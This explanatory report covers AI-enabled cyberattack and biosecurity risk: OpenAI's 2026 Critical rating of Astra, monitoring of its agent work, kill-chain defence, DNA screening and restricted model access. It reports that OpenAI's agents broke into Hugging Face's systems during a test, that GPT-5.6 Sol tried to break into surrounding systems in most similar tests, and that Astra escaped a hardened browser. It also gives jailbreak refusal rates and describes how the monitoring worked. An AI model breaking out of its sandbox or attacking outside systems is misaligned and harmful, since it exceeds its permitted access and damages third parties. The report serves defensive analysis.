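OpenAI's ratings in 2026 are an example of how a company responded to real warnings. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High for computer attack if the model removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

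On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, and in tests on a newer set of 20 flaws it had also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts had seen it break out of a hardened browser.

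The High rating came six months before the first public doubt about Critical, and the confirmation followed 25 days later. But a High rating doesn't predict when a model will become Critical. The August tests gave some warning about Astra before its release, but people inside OpenAI were already working with it by then.

In response to the August warning, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold as of 18 August. Monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless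 they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. At Astra's refusal rate, someone with ten independent tries would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, though OpenAI has other safeguards behind them. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced attack skills to a small group of testers at first.

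An incident, rather than a rating, prompted at least one of these measures. In July, during a test of their attack skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so an outside company was harmed before any model received the top rating. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the test ran without them.

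OpenAI later tested models under conditions like those of the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra did so in none. Astra's result is stronger evidence the more tests were run. If there were 50, its true rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August the company paused some work on Astra and let other work continue under stricter controls. It can argue that those controls met the required standard and that the rating was not yet certain. But it judged its own compliance. It was also still defining some of its security requirements in the weeks after the July break-in, although the High rating had given it months to prepare. On 28 August it restarted its largest training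 run but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

Late preparation can also cause problems for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The August announcement gave people who maintain software elsewhere a sign that attacks might become easier, but it did not identify which of their programs had flaws.

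### Skills that arrive after release

Tests before release measure what a system can do at that time, with the tools and budget the testers used. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that developers can now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. For example, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company twice as often as the first checkpoint.

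Users can also improve a system's results without changing the model. AISI finds that recent models benefit most from higher token limits, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens than the testers used has a more capable system than they did.

New tools can remove the warning. The figure of 5.6 months in the earlier example applies only if the missing skill improves gradually. If somebody publishes software that does the missing step well, the success rate can go from 2 to 50 percent in a day for everyone who already has access to the model. Monthly tests would not help much, but testing the model with the missing skill supplied would show the danger before release.

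Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers reassessing a released model after changing it enough to add meaningful new abilities, and it monitors its models in use. But a new tool from another company can add abilities without changing the model, so testers also need to retest old models when better tools appear.

Test results go out of date. If a system fails a hundred attempts, its success rate is probably below 3 percent on that day. If better tools and further training then double its odds of success every month, that limit rises to about 20 percent after three months. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it if a retest goes badly. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, so testers have to allow for later gains before it is released.

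## Defending the steps that attackers cannot avoid

If every step of a task must succeed, a defender needs to block only one, as long as attackers can't get around it. In the invented fraud, a bank can't stop a criminal from choosing victims or writing letters, but it can hold a suspicious payment for a day while it checks with the customer. That protection doesn't depend on the AI system being bad at writing or talking.

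A *chokepoint* is a step that every practical route to a harm must go through, which makes it the best place to defend. In an attack tree, it is a cut set with one member.

### The kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides a break-in to a computer network into seven stages. The three worked for the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin and adapted the term *kill chain* from the US military, which uses it for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

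| Stage | What the attacker does | One possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | chooses and studies a target | watch for unusual visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | prepares the malicious file | recognise the tool that made it |
| Delivery | gets the file to the target | train staff to spot it |
| Exploitation | makes the malicious code run | repair known flaws |
| Installation | secures lasting access | use antivirus software |
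| Command and control | directs the software from outside | block its outgoing connections |
| Actions on objectives | steals or damages data | keep records of who opened what |

An attacker has to get through every stage, so a defence that works at any one stage stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no built-in advantage, contrary to the usual view.

The chain alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Suppose defenders independently stop 30 percent of attempts at each stage. A single attempt then succeeds about 8 percent of the time, but an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The argument also depends on defenders learning from failed attempts. Attackers reuse tools and servers to save money, so defenders can learn from each attempt what to look for next time. If they learn enough to stop 50 percent at each stage,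 the chance that an attempt succeeds falls below 1 percent.

The paper illustrates this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered that the attackers had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In March, the attackers changed their delivery method but reused the exploit, and the defenders, who had updated their systems, stopped them again. By June, the defenders had protection at five stages.

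This advantage lasts only while new tools are hard to make. The models that broke into AISI's hardened network built and repaired their own tools, and defenders have less to recognise when an attacker can easily replace everything after each failure. Defenders also learn little from an attacker who moves to a new victim after each failure, unless the victims share what they find.

### When attackers skip or repeat stages

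Microsoft points out that attackers don't always follow every stage of the kill chain. Someone who already has a working password, for example, may not need to exploit a flaw to get in. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that Lockheed Martin almost missed such an intruder in 2011, because the intruder was using valid credentials and looked like a new member of staff. The company still repelled the attack with its kill chain method. An intruder who skips a stage avoids the defences there, but one who wants data still has to find it and take it out.

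Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that the kill chain model reinforces an old habit of guarding the edge of the network against malicious software. Hutchins and colleagues did want defenders to move detection to earlier stages. In 2017, Paul Pols developed a longer model with 18 stages that attackers can combine in different ways. *Unified Kill Chain*, a set of notes on his work, recommends concentrating on the stages that attackers use most often or can't do without, instead of the earliest ones.

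That advice fits the missing-skill argument better. Blocking a late stage can be enough if every attacker has to pass it, and does more good than blocking an early stage that they can skip. But even such a stage may offer more than one way through. Hutchins and colleagues' exploitation stage includes tricking a person as well as using a flaw in software, so repairing the software doesn't stop an attacker who switches to tricking people.

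### Which stages cost attackers most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to find the stages of a cyberattack where AI would help attackers most. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other attack records, they chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

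Ten security experts at Google then studied 13 major attacks since 2010 and estimated what it would cost a typical Google security expert, in days of work and other spending, to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
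|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Finally, they proposed testing AI models on the skills that the bottlenecks require, and measuring how much a model reduces the time or expertise needed. Help with one stage can't save an attacker more than that stage's share of the total cost. A model that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of the average attack by 18 percent, while one that made installation free would cut it by only 3 percent. Defenders should therefore look first at stages that are expensive now and that AI does well.

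These costs are for attackers who can already carry out every stage. If an amateur can't do weaponization and can't hire someone who can, an AI system that supplies the skill makes the attack possible rather than just 36 percent cheaper. The framework is therefore better suited to studying existing attackers than new ones. The sample is also small enough that one attack can greatly change an average. The last stage cost an average of $525,000 in the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 excluding the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds.

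The first results are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed at most 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40 percent at avoiding detection and identification, 30 percent at developing malicious software, 11 percent at gathering information and 6 percent at exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI mostly gave attackers more speed and scale, not breakthrough abilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) warned in their summary of the work, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, that existing tests often overlooked how attackers hide and how they keep their access.

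Exploiting flaws was the weakest of the four skills in these scores, so a defender who relied on them would have expected that stage to stay safe from AI. A year later, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in 72 percent of the Firefox trials. The tests are too different to compare directly, but AI had become good at exploiting flaws.

### When an easier step brings more attacks

Making a step easier doesn't always lead to more attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* asks why criminals who carry out a thousand attacks of some kind each week don't carry out two thousand. One possible reason is a *rate-limiting step*, which gets much harder the more often attackers do it, for example because they run out of companies with a particular weakness. Another is a *thermostatic effect*, a response that grows with the number of attacks, such as a police crackdown.

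They conclude that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it meets three conditions:

- It helps with every rate-limiting step.
- No important thermostatic effect is holding the attacks down.
- It doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

For example, they expected AI to add little to attacks that flood a large website with traffic. These attacks depend on poorly protected computers to send the traffic and on profitable targets without protection, and AI wouldn't greatly increase the supply of either. They expected more growth in scams that require long exchanges with many victims, because an AI agent could take over the repetitive work.

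The first condition matters most for choosing a chokepoint. Suppose criminals can defraud a hundred people a day but can launder the money from only twenty of those thefts. If they commit only the thefts they can profit from, better scam letters won't bring them more victims, but a bank that cuts their laundering capacity to ten thefts a day will halve the number of victims.

The condition is too strict when steps compete for the same person's time. If a fraudster spends three hours writing to each victim and one hour moving the money, a system that does all the writing lets him defraud four times as many people, even though it doesn't help him move the money. DeepMind's method of adding up costs fits this case. Defenders therefore need to know whether a step sets a separate limit on the number of attacks or just takes up attackers' time.

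Golden Gate Institute praises the detail of DeepMind's work but notes that it leaves out skills such as money laundering. This omission matters because, for many thefts, a bank may be better placed than the victim's security staff to block a step the attacker needs.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In biology, the main physical chokepoint is the purchase of synthetic DNA. The companies that make it can check both the order and the customer. The 2025 laboratory trial gave novices their materials, so it didn't measure how many people this step would stop.

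Most screening of DNA orders has been voluntary. Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies follow shared rules but cannot enforce them. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from one that doesn't. One careless supplier can also undo the work of the others, because a malicious buyer needs only one.

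NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must not run jobs unless approved screening software has authorised them, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so much of the screening was still voluntary in late 2026.

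The policy's largest gap in coverage is that it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that American experts are also concerned that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves out machines already in use, and gives NIST a great deal of work without guaranteed funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that screening covers synthetic DNA but not other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

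Congress could close some of these gaps. A Senate bill from January 2026, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would cover every company selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and extend the rules to resellers and sales abroad. California is considering a similar law, though Gammack warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

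Rules in one large market may also influence suppliers elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without an international agreement. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Imperfect screening can still be useful. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, which wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still lack full screening, so another goal is to keep buyers from working out which ones. Reporting also makes imperfect screening more useful. If a refused order leads to a police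 inquiry, an attacker can't keep trying as easily as a fraudster who rings the next number.

Monrad and colleagues also admit that AI agents and new laboratory techniques may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are improved. They are working on better methods, but accept that screening may become less reliable than they had hoped. They plan to add controls on other physical materials, contract research companies and automated laboratories, so an attacker who gets past one control might still face another.

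### Restricting who can use a model

When an AI model supplies a missing skill, getting access to the model can become a step that attackers cannot avoid. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. An attacker with similar training would need access to the model but not security expertise.

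Anthropic therefore first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. OpenAI's planned limits on Astra's attack skills are a similar restriction.

How much such a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Protecting a user from a flaw is also a conjunctive task, because someone has to find the flaw, confirm it, repair it and get the repair onto the user's computer. Mythos Preview mainly sped up the first step. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found. Anthropic had professionals check the most serious ones before reporting them, partly to avoid swamping the developers. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating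 in 89 percent of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues said they might eventually have to relax this human review.

Epoch AI found that reports of flaws increased in April and May, which suggests that defenders did use the time to search. The increase is weaker evidence that users were safer, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. Publishing a fix can help an attacker work out what was wrong, and Mythos Preview could write exploits for known flaws that many users hadn't yet fixed.

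The delay ends when someone releases a comparable model without the restrictions. If Mythos Preview's lead over the trend was about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, other leading models would catch up around November 2026. Models that anyone can download usually trail the leading ones. If they were six months behind the trend, they would reach this level around May 2027, but both figures are uncertain.

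Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare AI with *fuzzers*, programs that find flaws by feeding software large amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for securing software. The researchers accept that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if AI companies release models carelessly. Defenders should therefore use a head start for work that will still help after the head start ends, such as repairing flaws or replacing old software.

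### What makes a good chokepoint

A step is a good chokepoint if attackers have few ways around it, defenders can see when someone attempts it, and AI is unlikely to do it for the attacker soon. Guarding it should also put little burden on defenders and on the honest people who have to take the same step. The table gives rough judgments for late 2026.

| Possible chokepoint | Few workarounds? | Easy to observe? | Cheap to guard? | Hard for AI to take over? |
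|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's poor phone conversation | no, a person can call | no | yes, it costs nothing | no |
| Paying out stolen money | partly | yes | partly, since delays annoy customers | partly |
| Moving through a guarded network | partly | yes, if staff are watching | no | no |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | partly | yes, where suppliers screen | partly | partly |
| Getting access to the strongest model | only until others match it | yes | partly, since it also delays defenders | yes, while its owner controls it |

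None of these is good on every count, but the most durable ones depend on the consent of someone other than the attacker. However skilled an AI system becomes, it needs the bank to release a payment or a supplier to send an order, unless it can deceive them or find another route. AI's weakness at phone conversation protects people only until the system improves, and nobody can decide to keep that protection in place.

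A defender who can't find a single good chokepoint can guard several steps that together block every route. In the office building example, this would mean controlling both the employee's key and the colleague who might open the door. Guarding several steps takes more resources, and one forgotten route can still make the defense useless.

### Defences that expire and layers that fail together

A defence that relies on AI lacking a skill stops working when AI gains that skill. Before 2026, people who were slow to patch their software had some protection because exploits were hard to write. Nobody had designed this protection, so nobody was responsible for checking whether it still worked.

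Defenders can write down which skill each defence assumes attackers lack, and retest that assumption with every important new model. They also need to start on a replacement early enough to finish before the defence fails. Suppose a bank needs nine months to replace its phone checks, and AI's odds of fooling them double every month. To finish before AI succeeds half the time, the bank has to start when the success rate is about 0.2 percent. At that rate, testers would need about 1,500 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one success, so the bank should probably act on a forecast rather than wait for a test in which AI fools the checks.

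Extra layers of defence can all fail together if they rely on attackers lacking the same skill. Suppose a bank protects large payments with voice recognition, a phone call from its staff and a video call. If each check stops 90 percent of attempted frauds and they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But all three work only if a machine can't convincingly imitate a customer. If one fraudster in ten has a system that can, about 10 percent of attempts get through, a hundred times as many as the bank expected.

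If the bank replaced the video call with a one-day delay that still stopped 90 percent of those fraudsters, only about 1 percent of frauds would get through. The delay is no better than the video call against an ordinary fraudster, but it doesn't fail when AI learns to imitate people.

DNA screening may have a shared weakness of this kind. Gammack notes that most current systems compare orders with databases of known dangers, so a limitation of that method affects many suppliers at once. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain a common list and test the screening software. This should help suppliers with weak screening improve, but every supplier could miss a danger that the list omits, which makes independent testing more important.

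Gronvall calls screening one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals for outbreaks. These measures don't prevent an attack, and a vaccine for one disease may not help against another. But a well-prepared hospital can save lives no matter which supplier missed a dangerous order, and also when a disease spreads naturally.
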